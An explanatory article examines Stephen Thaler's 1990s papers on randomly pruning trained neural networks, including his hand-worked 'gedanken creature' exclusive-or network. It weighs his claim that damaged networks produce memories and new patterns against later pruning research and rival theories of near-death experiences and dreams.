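# Stephen Thaler's "virtual input" and near-death neural network papers of the 1990s

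## What happened when Thaler destroyed trained neural networks?

In the 1990s, the American physicist Stephen Thaler published several papers on how small neural networks behave when damaged. A neural network is a program of simple linked units that learns a task from examples. Thaler trained such networks, then cut their connections at random while holding their inputs constant. He reported that the damaged networks kept producing patterns from their training, and sometimes new patterns. He called this the virtual input effect and offered it as an explanation of near-death experiences, dreams and human creativity.

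Thaler worked at the time for the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas in Missouri. *The machine that invents* (Hesman, 2004), an article in the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch*, says that in his day job he used a powerful laser to crystallise diamond and built neural networks to guide the experiments. *Relevant Scientific Papers by S. L. Thaler*, a list from Imagination Engines, the company he later founded, includes a 1993 paper on a network that predicted the Raman spectrum (a pattern of scattered laser light that helps identify a material) of graphite turning into diamond. He destroyed networks at home in the evenings, with a program he called the Grim Reaper.

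Four papers set out the idea. "4-2-4 encoder death" is a four-page paper in the proceedings of the 1993 World Congress on Neural Networks. "'Virtual Input' Phenomena within the Death of a Simple Pattern Associator" appeared in the journal *Neural Networks* in January 1995. A pattern associator is a network trained to produce a given output pattern for each of a set of input patterns. The other two papers appeared in the *Journal of Near-Death Studies*. "Death of a Gedanken Creature" (Thaler, 1995) applied the effect to an imaginary animal in a thought experiment, and "The Death Dream and Near-Death Darwinism" (Thaler, 1996) extended it to religion and evolution.

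### Units, weights and cuts

Each unit in a network receives numbers from other units. A number travels along a connection, which multiplies it by a connection weight. The receiving unit adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold. Above the threshold it sends a signal onward, and below it stays silent. Suppose two neighbours each send a 1, over weights of 0.8 and −0.3, to a unit with a threshold of 0.4. The sum is 0.5, so the unit fires. (Many networks use a smooth version of this rule, so that a unit can also give values between 0 and 1.)

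Programmers often store the threshold as one more weight. They add a "bias unit" that always sends a 1 and, in this example, connect it with a weight of −0.4, so the receiving unit fires whenever the whole sum exceeds zero. This method matters a good deal in Thaler's 1995 experiment.

Units usually sit in layers. Signals enter at the input layer, pass through one or more hidden layers and leave at the output layer. During training, a program repeatedly presents an example, compares the output with the correct answer and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. What the network has learned is stored in its weights. The 4-2-4 encoder in Thaler's first title is a textbook example, with four inputs, two hidden units and four outputs. One input is on at a time, and the network must turn on the matching output. Because the signal has to pass through only two hidden units, the network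 must find a compact code for the four patterns.

Thaler used pruning, which sets a weight to zero, to represent the death of a synapse or a neuron. A single cut can have a large effect or none. In the example above, the unit stops firing if the 0.8 connection is cut, because the sum falls to −0.3, but it still fires if the −0.3 connection is cut, because the sum is then 0.8. Thaler also used perturbation, which changes a weight by a small random amount but leaves the connection in place.

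### The virtual input effect

Thaler's simplest illustration comes from a 1996 article for the magazine *PC AI*, which Imagination Engines keeps on its website. A network learns to turn an angle into the coordinates of a point on a circle of radius 1, so every correct output (x, y) satisfies x² + y² = 1. Thaler then holds the input at 45 degrees and applies small random perturbations to the weights.

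As a made-up example, suppose the healthy network outputs (0.71, 0.71) for 45 degrees, but the disturbed network outputs (0.50, 0.87). This point lies on the circle and is the correct output for 60 degrees, so anyone who saw only the output would conclude that the input had changed to 60. This apparent 60 degrees is the virtual input. Now suppose the disturbed network outputs (0.60, 0.60). The squares add up to 0.72, so the point lies inside the circle, and a healthy network would not produce it for any angle. Thaler counts such outputs as new. As he increased the perturbations, the outputs gradually moved off the circle.

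The effect of a disturbance depends on where in the network it occurs. If every weight leaving the input grows by a third, an input of 45 degrees sends the hidden units the same signals that 60 degrees would have sent before, so the network outputs the correct point for 60 degrees, which is still on the circle. If the weights feeding the two outputs shrink by 15 percent and the outputs have no bias, the answer for 45 degrees shrinks to (0.60, 0.60), which is off the circle. Real random disturbances are less uniform than either case. Changing just one of the input weights can give the hidden layer a combination of signals that no angle would produce, and the output may land near the circle or well away from it.

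A "virtual input" is the input that would have produced the output if the network had been intact. This definition is uncontroversial, but the claim that random damage often produces learned outputs, and does so in some regular order as the damage grows, needs evidence.

### What the cutting experiments found

At the same time, Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut at Carnegie Mellon University were lesioning small networks to imitate the symptoms of dyslexia. According to Imagination Engines' *IEI History*, Thaler's networks differed in having no meaningful input. Any change in the output therefore had to come from the damage.

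Yam's *Daisy, Daisy* (1993), published in *Scientific American* in May 1993, gave the first public figures. According to Science Frontiers' *Computers can have near-death experiences!* (1993), a digest of Yam's report, networks with 10 to 60 percent of their connections cut generated mostly nonsense. As the damage approached 90 percent, learned information made up more and more of the output. Untrained networks produced only nonsense. Tech Monitor added that near 90 percent the network sometimes produced "whimsical states", values that were absent from the training and that a healthy network would not produce. Bradbury's *Neural Networks and NDEs* (1993) quoted a summary of a *Daily Telegraph* story that differs slightly. In that version, the network was only partially trained, and near 90 percent its output resembled the training data but did not match it. All these accounts rely on Thaler's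 own description, so their agreement adds little. None gives the number of networks he destroyed or his rule for deciding when an output counted as learned.

Thaler's later account of the 1995 paper, Imagination Engines' *Virtual Input Phenomena*, gives more detail and a different order of events. The network took three whole numbers as input and produced a pattern with fourfold symmetry. Thaler held the input at (0, 0, 0) and cut between 0 and 30 percent of the weights at random. The output mostly moved from one trained pattern to another until 20 percent of the weights were gone, when a less symmetric shape appeared. Thaler calls an output like this, which resembles the training patterns but is not one of them, a confabulation.

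When all three inputs are zero, cutting the connections from them has no effect, because any weight multiplied by zero gives zero. The hidden units receive a signal only from the bias units. Imagination Engines notes that Thaler cut those connections as well, which is how the hidden layer could change. In a network with one hidden layer, each hidden unit then has only two possible states, depending on whether its bias connection is intact or cut. Six hidden units, for example, could show at most 64 patterns, however long the cutting went on. Cuts between the hidden layer and the output add further variety. The 20 percent figure overstates the effective damage, because it counts input connections that are idle from the start. In a hidden unit with three input connections and one bias connection, these are three of the four incoming connections.

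The two accounts contradict each other where they overlap. Between 10 and 20 percent damage, the 1993 networks produced mostly nonsense, while the 1995 network produced mostly memories. Differences between the networks could well explain this. A 4-2-4 encoder has very little redundancy, while a network with surplus hidden units tolerates more cuts, and the idle input connections in the 1995 design would have delayed the breakdown further. If so, the percentages describe particular networks, and neither order of events is a general law of how networks fail.

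Thaler's best-known demonstration does not settle the order in which memories and inventions appear. In Hesman's account, Thaler taught a network the words of some Christmas carols on Christmas Eve 1989, then used his "Grim Reaper" program to cut its connections. The network produced perfectly remembered carols after the first cuts and invented lines as the damage deepened, ending with "All men go to good earth in one eternal silent night." Imagination Engines dates the same evening to 1988 and says new lyrics dominated the output. Thaler (1998), in *The Emerging Intelligence and Its Critical Look at Us*, credits a shorter form of the line to a Creativity Machine, his later design in which a second network picks out the useful products of a disturbed one. Because these accounts differ on the date, the wording and the apparatus, the carol story is best treated as an anecdote.

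The order of outputs differed again when Thaler perturbed the weights. In the *PC AI* article, he trained a network on twelve poses of a human volunteer, fixed its inputs and applied small disturbances to randomly chosen weights. The network produced a succession of stick figures in postures that Thaler judged by eye to be believable, and none of those he showed matched the twelve it had learned. With a similar network for car silhouettes, stronger disturbances eventually produced nonsense.

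The press reports mention only one control, a comparison with untrained networks, and it is weaker than it looks. Untrained networks normally start with small weights, so their outputs stay near the middle of the range and don't resemble any pattern of zeros and ones. Training makes the weights large, and large weights push outputs towards the extremes whether or not the network is recalling a memory. In a 4-2-4 encoder, 4 of the 16 possible on-off outputs are trained patterns, so a random output would match a "memory" a quarter of the time if all 16 were equally likely. A better control would randomly shuffle a trained network's weights and then destroy the network in the same way.

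### Why a damaged network might produce memories

Thaler offered two mechanisms. One is cancellation, which he described to Yam in a passage that Bradbury quotes. Thaler argued that in a fully trained network, the weighted signals arriving at a unit are about equal in size and opposite in sign, so they tend to add up to zero. A unit may therefore be unaffected when many connections are lost, and a few surviving ones can be enough to produce reasonably coherent output.

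Simple arithmetic only partly supports this explanation. If a unit has twenty incoming signals, ten worth +1 and ten worth −1, they sum to zero. Cutting ten at random typically leaves a sum about 2.3 away from zero, and cutting eighteen leaves it about 1.4 away. The disturbance therefore peaks at middling damage and then falls, which agrees with the press reports. But cutting just two connections also typically leaves the sum about 1.4 away from zero, so on this simple model 10 percent damage should be no worse than 90 percent. The 1993 networks were already producing nonsense at 10 percent. A more basic problem is that a sum near zero means the unit is undisturbed, but doesn't explain why the surviving connections should carry a trained pattern.

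The other mechanism, internal completion, is a better explanation. Thaler illustrates it with three dice that have letters on five faces and a blank on the sixth. Someone who rolls c-blank-t automatically sees "cat". In a damaged network, the gaps arise inside the network itself. A cut connection delivers a zero, as does an intact connection from a silent unit, and the receiving unit can't distinguish them. Thaler supposes the same happens in brains, where the surviving network responds to dead cells as if they were live but silent. The intact part of the network then processes the altered pattern like any other and assigns it to one of the answers it has learned.

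A damaged network can assign altered patterns to known categories only while enough of it survives. Thaler attributes the run of familiar outputs mainly to cuts in the first layer of connections, which leave the later layers able to classify the altered pattern, though he allows for similar errors in the second layer. He attributes new outputs to advanced damage, which weakens the network's ability to classify. The circle example supports the same conclusion, because an error near the input still passes through the rest of the network, while an error at the last layer goes straight into the output.

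Internal completion is also more likely in networks that sort their inputs into a few categories. A network with a continuous range of answers, like the circle network, has no small set of responses to return to. Thaler claimed that the effect requires only units that add up incoming signals. Such units are enough for damage to change the output, but the output will be familiar only if the remaining network also tends strongly towards its trained answers.

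Internal completion fits the 1995 account, in which the network produced memories under light damage and a confabulation later, but it fits the 1993 reports poorly. In a 4-2-4 encoder with only a tenth of its connections left, a given input has about a 2 percent chance of still having a path to a given output, so little of the network is left to do the completing.

### Recent work on damage and noise

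Physicists have recently returned to the question of how networks fail, using far larger networks and proper measurements. In *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks*, Pan, Aggarwal and Pixley (2026) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, then switched off hidden units at random while showing them real test images. They averaged the results over 20 training runs and 100 random patterns of damage per trained network. In networks that had lost a tenth of their units at random during training, accuracy fell to 10 percent, the score expected from guessing among ten digits, when more than about 60 percent of the units were off. The physicists call this phase "dementia".

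This experiment is the closest modern counterpart to Thaler's random cuts, and it shows no recovery of performance under heavy damage. It is not a replication, though, because Pan and colleagues removed whole units. They avoided cutting single connections because enough random cuts will disconnect the output from the input. They also measured correct answers to changing images. A digit classifier always names one of ten digits, so answering "7" to a picture of a 3 is an error by their measure but a memory by Thaler's.

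In *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning*, Pesce, He and Caldarelli (2026) went beyond 90 percent, removing up to 98 percent of a network's connections with minimal loss of performance. But they removed the smallest weights and retrained the network after each of 5,000 steps. Without the retraining, performance degraded rapidly. When they instead kept the same number of connections chosen at random, the resulting network could not learn the task at all. Thaler cut connections at random and did not retrain, so this result does not support a late return of memories. Pesce and colleagues also tracked how evenly the network spread its answers over the ten classes, and this evenness collapsed together with accuracy. A badly damaged network put most images into a few classes. That does not look much like a succession of memories, although they varied the image at each level of damage, while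 Thaler varied the damage and kept the input fixed.

Work on noise supports one half of internal completion. In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) fed 1.3 million images of pure random noise to an intact vision transformer, a modern type of network, which had been trained on 1.4 billion pairs of images and captions. They used a second, simpler network to split the transformer's internal activity into separate features, then checked which real photographs activated each feature most. Many of the features extracted from noise alone corresponded to coherent concepts. When the researchers added some of these features to the transformer's activity, it relabelled unrelated images accordingly. The features were only partly stable, since two separately trained sets shared between 14 and 35 percent of them, depending on the layer.

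A trained network, then, does impose learned categories on signals that contain none, and internal completion depends on this. But the noise in this experiment entered through the input, and every weight stayed intact. Suresh and colleagues did not test whether cutting connections while holding the input constant would activate the same concepts.

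## How does the dying "gedanken creature" work, and what does it prove?

In "Death of a Gedanken Creature", Thaler describes an imaginary animal whose brain is a neural network small enough to work through by hand. ("Gedanken" is German for "thoughts", as in *Gedankenexperiment*, a thought experiment.) He damages this brain and follows the effect on the animal's behaviour, then repeats the exercise on a computer with a somewhat larger network. He wants to show, using only ordinary arithmetic, that a dying brain could register things that are not there.

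### The healthy creature

The creature's universe contains only food and predators. The creature has two sensory cells, each of which sends a signal of 0 or 1. Equal signals, {0,0} or {1,1}, mean food, and unequal signals, {1,0} or {0,1}, mean a predator. Behind the sensory cells are a hidden neuron and an output neuron, which controls movement. An output of 0 makes the creature approach and eat, and an output of 1 makes it flee.

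Each sensory cell connects to both neurons, and these four connections each have a weight of +1. A fifth connection, from the hidden neuron to the output neuron, has a weight of −2. The hidden neuron fires if its inputs add up to more than 1.5, and the output neuron fires if its inputs add up to more than 0.5.

| Sensory cells | Sum at hidden neuron | Hidden neuron sends | Sum at output neuron | Output | Action |
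|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {0,0} food | 0 | 0 | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 | approach |
| {1,0} predator | 1 | 0 | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 | 1 | flee |
| {0,1} predator | 1 | 0 | 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 | flee |
| {1,1} food | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 | approach |

Logicians call this function "exclusive or". Its output is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is on. It is a classic problem in neural network research because a network with no hidden neurons cannot compute it. Here the hidden neuron detects when both cells are on, and its −2 cancels the +2 that reaches the output neuron directly. The creature's brain is a standard teaching example. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985) printed a network with the same wiring, weights and thresholds in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, ten years before Thaler's paper.

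Thaler points out that the creature has no categories besides food and predator, so it would treat a bee or a drinks-can tab that fell into its universe as one or the other.

### The first death

Thaler kills the creature as it is about to eat a meal of {1,1}. Its circulation fails and the hidden neuron dies first, which reduces the −2 connection to zero. The output neuron still receives +1 from each sensory cell, and the sum of 2 exceeds its threshold, so it fires and the creature flees from its food. This is a minimal example of the virtual input effect, because the dying network produces the output that a predator would have caused. Thaler calls it a "canonical hallucination".

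Next, the connections from the sensory cells also fail. The output neuron now receives no input, so it outputs 0, which means food. There really is food in front of the creature, so Thaler calls the response "coincidentally correct", but he still counts it as a hallucination because no signal from the senses reaches the brain.

Thaler presents this as one possible sequence. His paper does not list the others, but they are easy to work out. Five connections can fail in 120 different orders. In 108 of these, the output of a creature facing {1,1} changes from food to predator and back. In the other 12, the two direct connections to the output neuron fail first, and the output stays at food. A creature facing a predator changes its output once, from predator to food, when it loses the direct connection from the active cell. A creature facing {0,0} never hallucinates a predator, because all its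 signals are already zero and cutting connections changes nothing.

So the simple creature can have at most one false alarm before it dies. Thaler needed a larger neural network to get anything like a stream of changing impressions.

### The evolved creature

In Thaler's story, chance mutations over many generations give the creature more hidden neurons, which make it less vulnerable to injury. The evolved brain has 15 connection weights and 6 neurons. These numbers fit a network with two sensory cells, five hidden neurons and one output neuron (2 × 5 connections into the hidden layer and 5 out of it). Thaler trained this network on the same exclusive-or task with back-propagation, rather than choosing the weights by hand as he had before. Back-propagation works backwards from the error in the output to determine how to adjust each weight.

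He then simulated 10,000 deaths by cutting connections at random, and recorded the outputs. He held both sensory cells at 1/2 throughout, intending the creature to sense neither food nor predator. Any food or predator in the output would then have to come from inside the network.

Thaler plotted how often each output value occurred and found peaks at 0 and 1, the values for food and predator, and three new peaks at 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73. He suggests that 0.50 could mean nothing at all, or an equal mixture of food and predator. The value 0.27 could be somewhat dangerous food, such as prey with a killer instinct, and 0.73 could be a slow predator that a brave creature might manage to eat. If the creatures had a language, he writes, they would have a folklore of beasts that are part food and part enemy. He adds that the creature doesn't have to die completely, since damaging or temporarily weakening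 a few connections would be enough to produce the new values.

Thaler acknowledges that humans supply these interpretations. He says the new values would just be confusing signals to the creature's "propelling organ", and the creature would need further networks to give them any meaning.

### What the simple creature can show

Thaler's arithmetic is correct, and it shows that damage alone can make a network respond as if its input had changed. But much of the rest is built into the creature's design. The checks below are not in Thaler's paper, but readers can repeat most of them by hand or with a calculator.

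The simple creature has only two possible outputs, and both are "memories", so it can't produce nonsense. If a coin toss controlled its movements, every toss would count as a recollection of food or of a predator. The creature therefore can't be used to test the claim that a damaged network tends to produce things it has learned, because no result could count against that claim.

The meaning of the final state is also arbitrary. A completely disconnected output neuron outputs 0, and the creature "sees" food only because Thaler assigned 0 to food. He could have had equal signals mean predators and unequal signals mean food, with 0 making the creature flee and 1 making it approach. The same wiring would have worked equally well, but the dead brain would have registered a predator.

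Thaler also says that damage can cause the same network activity as a real object, so the creature could not tell them apart. This is only partly true of his own example. In his diagram of the first stage of death, the hidden neuron still fires, but its signal no longer reaches the output neuron. In a healthy creature, the hidden neuron fires only for {1,1} food, so the damaged brain combines the hidden activity for food with the output for a predator, which never happens in a healthy one. In his text, the hidden neuron itself dies, and both neurons then match their state for a real predator. In both versions, the organ that moves the creature receives the same signal as it would for a real predator. Whether the creature has the same "experience" depends on which parts of the network count towards experience, which Thaler does not specify.

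### Where the hybrids may come from

The evolved creature can produce values between 0 and 1, so it can depart from its training. But its output is still a single number, so any value between food and predator will look like a mixture of the two, whatever caused it. A network with one output cannot produce something unrelated to both, the way a network trained on pictures of cars can produce a meaningless scribble.

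The three new values also have a possible explanation that involves no hybrids. Back-propagation does not work with the simple creature's all-or-nothing thresholds. As Rumelhart and colleagues explain, it needs a rule in which the output changes smoothly with the input, and in most of their experiments they used the logistic function:

f(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here x is the total input to a neuron, including its bias, and e is about 2.718. The function gives values near 0 for large negative inputs and near 1 for large positive ones. At x = −1, 0, and +1, it gives 0.27, 0.50, and 0.73, which are Thaler's three new values.

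Thaler does not name his output rule, so this is a conjecture. The match is also a little less striking than it looks, because the logistic function is symmetrical. If +1 gives 0.73, then −1 must give 0.27, so the two outer peaks amount to one coincidence. Still, the logistic function was a common choice, and it would make the output neuron send 0.50 when its total input is zero. Rumelhart and colleagues describe an undamaged network that failed to learn exclusive-or because its training got stuck. For two of the four patterns, its output neuron received a total input of zero and gave 0.5.

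Random cutting would often leave the output neuron with little or no input. Suppose each death continued until all 15 connections had gone, with one reading after every cut. On average, about 18 percent of the readings would come from networks whose output neuron had lost all five incoming connections. If its bias was close to zero, or Thaler had cut that too, these readings would all be about 0.50. About another 18 percent would come from networks with only one connection left into the output neuron. If that connection delivered a signal of +1 or −1, the output would be 0.73 or 0.27. This fits Thaler's view that the new values come from advanced damage. But they would then be the values of an almost disconnected neuron, and the "mutant" meal and the slow predator would have no basis in anything the network had learned.

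The trained weights and biases would settle the matter, but Thaler's paper does not include them or the number of connections he cut in each death.

### The missing comparisons

Holding the sensory cells at 1/2 can make even an undamaged network "hallucinate" a predator, so it is not the neutral blindfold Thaler intended. Training used only zeros and ones, so the network never learned how to respond to 1/2, but it still produces an output. In the simple creature, two inputs of 1/2 add up to 1, just as {1,0} does, so the hidden neuron stays silent, the output neuron fires, and the creature flees.

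The same can happen in a trained network. Rumelhart and colleagues published the weights of one that learned exclusive or with a single hidden neuron and five connections. With both inputs at 1/2 and no damage, it outputs about 0.88, which is also its output for a predator. Thaler's evolved creature had more hidden neurons and may have behaved differently, but without knowing its undamaged output, nobody can tell how much of the peak at 1 was due to dying.

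This small network also shows how much such a histogram depends on the weights. There are 32 ways to cut its five connections, counting the intact version. With the inputs held at 1/2 and the biases unchanged, 26 of the 32 versions give 0.84 or more, four give roughly 0.1 or less, and two give about 0.39. The histogram therefore has a large peak for predator, a small one for food and a single "hybrid" at a value that Thaler did not report. Cutting all five connections gives an output of almost 1, which registers as predator rather than as food, as it does in Thaler's simple creature.

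An untrained network would also be a useful comparison. Its outputs would probably lie near 0.50 with or without damage, so a peak there would not be evidence of a new idea built from memories. For the peaks at 0 and 1, a network with shuffled weights is again the better control.

Researchers could make all these comparisons by checking every combination of damage instead of simulating 10,000 random deaths. Each of the 15 connections can be cut or intact, which gives 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations. Including the six biases raises the number to 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, which an ordinary computer can still check quickly. The original weights may be lost, but anyone could train a few hundred new networks of the same size and see whether the peaks at 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73 recur. If the peaks move from one network to the next, they reflect the weights of Thaler's particular network.

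### Gunn's objection and Thaler's reply

Gunn (1998), a student of literature, criticized the creature in *Can Artificial Intelligence Have a Near-Death Experience?*, published in the *Journal of Near-Death Studies*. She objected that the creatures live in a closed world of zeros and ones, and asked what one of them would do with a number below 0 or above 1, or with the square root of −1. She also accused Thaler of treating a simulated death as an actual experience of death.

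To answer her question about numbers, the simple creature would classify an input of {2,0} as food, because the hidden neuron would fire and cancel the direct signal. It would do the same with {−1,0}. The square root of −1 can't be compared with a threshold, so the rule gives no result for it. Unfamiliar numbers therefore pose no special difficulty for the model, but the creature so easily classifies everything as food or predator that this supports her complaint that its world is closed. Her objection about experience is stronger, because Thaler's calculation yields a 0 or a 1 at an output neuron, and he needs a separate argument to connect that output to anything the creature feels.

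Thaler replied in the same issue that Gunn had ignored his warning about oversimplification. He said he had meant the creature to be extremely rudimentary, so that beginners could follow it with pencil and paper, and that networks working on real problems have far more states than on and off. The 1995 paper does warn of "a trade-off between clarity and fidelity to biophysics" and describes the example as only a starting point for generalisation.

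This is a fair defence of the creature as an illustration. It shows how a cut can produce a false signal, which would be harder to see in a more realistic network. But the creature's simplicity also means that the evidence has to come from larger networks, which can go wrong in many more ways. A network with 20 on-off outputs has 1,048,576 possible patterns. If it had learned ten of them, a random pattern would match one of the ten about once in 100,000 tries, so if the network kept returning to those ten after being damaged, that would need explaining. Thaler's network with the fourfold patterns, which Imagination Engines describes as producing mostly memories at first, is a test of this kind, and its result is stronger evidence than the evolved creature's 10,000 deaths.

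## Can dying networks explain dreams, hallucinations and near-death experiences?

Some people who come close to death later report seeing a tunnel or a bright light, reliving scenes from their lives, or looking down on their own bodies. According to *A neuroscientific model of near-death experiences* (Martial, Fritz and colleagues, 2025), 10 to 23 percent of people who survive a cardiac arrest report a near-death experience like this. Thaler thought the virtual input effect could explain these experiences, and that dreams and hallucinations were milder forms of the same thing.

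### From network to brain

Thaler starts with the senses, which encode the world as lists of numbers. The tongue, for example, encodes a food by how sweet, bitter, sour and salty it is. Networks deeper in the brain recognise familiar things from these lists. If a synapse fails, one of the numbers can drop to zero. Thaler calls the altered list a "neural forgery" of sensation. Internal completion then turns this list into something familiar. The misread pattern disturbs other groups of cells, so one failure can set off a chain of images and feelings.

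Thaler also thinks logical reasoning fails first, because it works step by step, like a string of Christmas lights that goes dark when one bulb fails. Recognition uses many pathways at once, so it fails gradually. A dying person would therefore still have impressions after losing the ability to question them.

To explain out-of-body experiences, Thaler suggests that the most recent memories dominate as they decay. A patient who nearly dies in surgery would then see the operating room. This explains the setting but not the viewpoint, because the patient never saw the room from the ceiling.

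### One scale from daydreams to death

In his 1996 paper, Thaler puts all experience that has no outside cause on a single scale. The scale runs from mental imagery and daydreams through dreams to hallucinations caused by stress, drugs and injury, then to near-death experience and a "virtual afterlife", and finally to no experience at all. Synapses weaken and recover at the lower end of the scale, while neurons die at the upper end.

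Sleep matters to this argument because it is the everyday case. Thaler supposes that the brain stops reinforcing memories during sleep, so the connections that store them weaken. This weakening acts as a signal to the rest of the network, which produces an image, and further weakening produces more images. He calls the process a "reversible micro-death".

Thaler links his account of dreams to a 1983 theory by Francis Crick and Graeme Mitchison. As Thaler reports it, the brain uses dreams to clear out false impressions, much as slow cooling removes defects from a heated metal. Thaler adds that some pattern-recognising areas stay active during sleep and respond to any new combination that is useful or comforting. Random weakening of synapses would supply more of these combinations. Crick and Mitchison's theory supports his account less than this suggests, because it treats the weakening of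 connections as a result of dreaming, whereas Thaler treats it as the cause.

Thaler's account also doesn't explain why vivid dreams are typical of REM sleep, when the brain's electrical activity resembles that of waking. If gradual decay caused dreams, there would be no obvious reason for vivid ones to be more common in such an active stage.

The upper part of the scale has a more serious problem. If greater disruption produced richer experience, near-death experiences should be most common after the worst brain damage, but the prevalence figures that Martial and colleagues collect don't fit this. Three percent of people with traumatic brain injury report a near-death experience, compared with 15 percent after a long stay in intensive care. Very similar experiences follow fainting and near-miss traffic accidents, and seem to be about as common as those in life-threatening situations. Brain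 injury can destroy the memory of an experience, so the 3 percent may be too low. But a driver who narrowly avoids a crash has lost no neurons, so Thaler would have to attribute the experience to stress alone, which he places well below near-death experience on his scale.

### The death dream

Thaler's "death dream" is the flood of memories and inventions that he expects when the whole cortex dies. He assumes that people judge time by counting events. As neurons fail faster, the remaining network would register more events per second, so the last moments could feel like eternity to the dying person but take only an instant on the clock. He compares this to a beam of light that is long in one direction but casts almost no shadow in another.

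According to the *Daily Telegraph* summary that Bradbury quotes, Thaler found that time seemed to slow down from the network's point of view. The simulations cannot support this, because they do not model time. The program cuts a connection, calculates the new output and then makes the next cut, so the network always has as long as it needs to respond. Thaler says in an appendix that he left the timing of neuron firings out of his account. The slowing can therefore only be an interpretation of the outputs.

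Each event in a brain takes time, because signals have to cross synapses and the surviving cells have to settle into a new pattern before anything can count as an impression. If a million neurons die during that interval, the survivors register one large change rather than a million small ones, so the number of deaths is a poor guide to the number of events. The supply of working cells is also shrinking, and those cells have to both produce the impressions and keep count of them.

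By a rough calculation, this is far from eternity. Rats deprived of oxygen have a burst of fast brain waves, at about 25 to 55 cycles per second, within the first 30 seconds. If every cycle carried a separate event, which is a generous assumption, there would be 750 to 1,650 events in that time. If a person normally registers one event per second, the half-minute would feel like 12 to 28 minutes. For it to feel like a year, the brain would need about a million events per second.

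People near death may still feel that time has stopped, but this need not involve a flood of events. *The dying-moment dream hypothesis* (Kayış, 2026) includes the same idea of event-counting, and also notes that the brain areas that track time deteriorate without oxygen. A person whose sense of time has failed might describe a short experience as endless, just as someone waking from an anaesthetic may have no idea how long they were unconscious.

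### The "double layer" argument

Thaler also argues against supernatural explanations. His model predicts that a dying brain generates an experience of its own. If near-death experiences were visits to another world, people should report two experiences, one produced by the brain and one from beyond it. Nobody reports such a "double layer", so he concludes that the single experience people report comes from the brain.

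The argument depends on the prediction that every dying brain produces an experience, which itself needs evidence. Someone who doubts the prediction has no reason to expect two layers. Most survivors of cardiac arrest also report nothing. Thaler can say that they forgot the experience or that their brains were not damaged enough to produce one, but a believer in an afterlife can explain a missing layer the same way. The believer could also say that the otherworldly part begins only after irreversible death, from which nobody returns to describe it.

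Even if the argument succeeded, it would show only that near-death experiences come from the brain. It would not favour disconnected synapses over oxygen shortage, a surge of brain chemicals or any other physical cause.

### Near-death Darwinism

The 1996 paper also applies the death dream to morality, religion and evolution, in a part that Thaler presents as speculation. He supposes that people model others on themselves, so the characters in a death dream share the dreamer's motives. People who think of themselves as kind would find themselves among trustworthy people, and those who think of themselves as greedy would enter a world of paranoia. This would be the origin of heaven and hell. Because the dream depends on self-image, believers in contradictory religions could each meet their own god.

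People would then have a reason to prepare for a good death dream by convincing themselves that they are righteous. Thaler thinks this competition may be stronger than the sexual urge. He uses it to explain ideas of good and evil, the appeal of religious groups, and criminal trials, which he says let jurors feel virtuous by condemning someone else. In his account, dreams and minor injuries give people a foretaste of the death dream and push them towards cooperation. He concludes that organisms struggle in order "to die well", and that Darwin missed this.

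None of this follows from the simulations, because Thaler's networks had no model of themselves, no moral beliefs and no offspring. The evolutionary claim is also hard to support, because an experience in the last seconds of life comes too late to affect how many children a person has. Thaler answers that people who survive injury or wake from dreams tell others what they saw. But then the survivors' stories influence society, and the final death dream plays no part. Fear of judgement could have the same influence even if no death dream ever occurred, since people only need to believe that they will be judged.

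One testable part of the theory is the claim that self-image shapes the experience. Kayış makes a similar proposal without citing Thaler and predicts more distressing near-death experiences among people with severe trauma, anxiety or unresolved moral conflict. He says that finding no such link would seriously weaken his hypothesis. Some evidence already suggests that culture affects the content. In the studies Kayış reviews, Thai accounts include messengers of the death god Yama, and Indian accounts often involve a clerk who discovers that the wrong person has been summoned. This fits Thaler's view that people meet what they expect, but nearly every brain-based theory would predict the same.

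### Bradbury's objections

Bradbury, then a doctoral student in cognition research at the Open University, raised two objections in 1993. The first concerned Thaler's early report that memories appeared when networks had lost almost 90 percent of their connections. Bradbury argued that people with that much damage could not describe anything afterwards. Since people do describe near-death experiences, Bradbury concluded that severed connections do not cause them.

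Thaler's 1995 paper contains a reply, though it does not mention Bradbury. He says that, as with the evolved creature, cutting or temporarily weakening "just a few connection weights" is enough to produce the experience. A person could then have the experience, recover and describe it.

This answers the objection, but it means giving up the 90 percent result as a model of what survivors experience. It also makes it harder to explain why most people don't hallucinate from ordinary neuron loss, which by the figures Thaler cites is about 1,000 a day out of 100 billion, or one in 100 million. "A few connections" is also a much larger share of a small network. The simple creature has only five, so cutting one removes 20 percent of them. Thaler needs to say how much disruption a human brain can tolerate before it starts to produce false impressions, and the toy networks can't be used to estimate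 that.

Bradbury's other objection was that only 5 percent of people with near-death experiences see their lives flash before them. If dying networks mainly release memories, these life reviews should be much more common. The 5 percent figure is doubtful, however. Bradbury credits it to an interview with the psychologist Susan Blackmore, but her 1991 article *Near-Death Experiences* gives no such figure for life reviews. It does give "1 in 20" as the share of American adults who had had a near-death experience, according to a 1982 Gallup poll, so Bradbury may have confused the two.

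The objection still holds whatever the exact number is, because Kayış reports that life reviews are generally absent from contemporary Japanese accounts. If releasing stored memories were a basic effect of dying neurons, it should happen in Japan too. Thaler could reply that his theory requires only a few remembered scenes, which some cultures don't describe as a review, but this would make the theory harder to test.

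### Rival models

Blackmore's own theory also relies on noise in a dying brain, but it explains the form of the experience better. Far more cells in the visual cortex serve the centre of vision than the edges. With the psychologist Tom Troscianko, Blackmore simulated random activity in cells arranged this way, which produced a bright patch in the middle that thinned out towards a speckled, dark edge. As the noise increased, the patch grew, which would look like moving through a tunnel towards a light. Thaler's theory predicts familiar scenes, and most people spend little time in tunnels.

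Blackmore also offers an explanation for why people seem to see from above in out-of-body experiences. People often remember scenes from that viewpoint, and when the senses fail, the brain may treat such a memory as reality because it is the most stable picture available. The theory also predicts that blind people with damaged eyes but a healthy visual cortex should see tunnels, while those with a damaged cortex should not. Nobody had tested this when Blackmore wrote.

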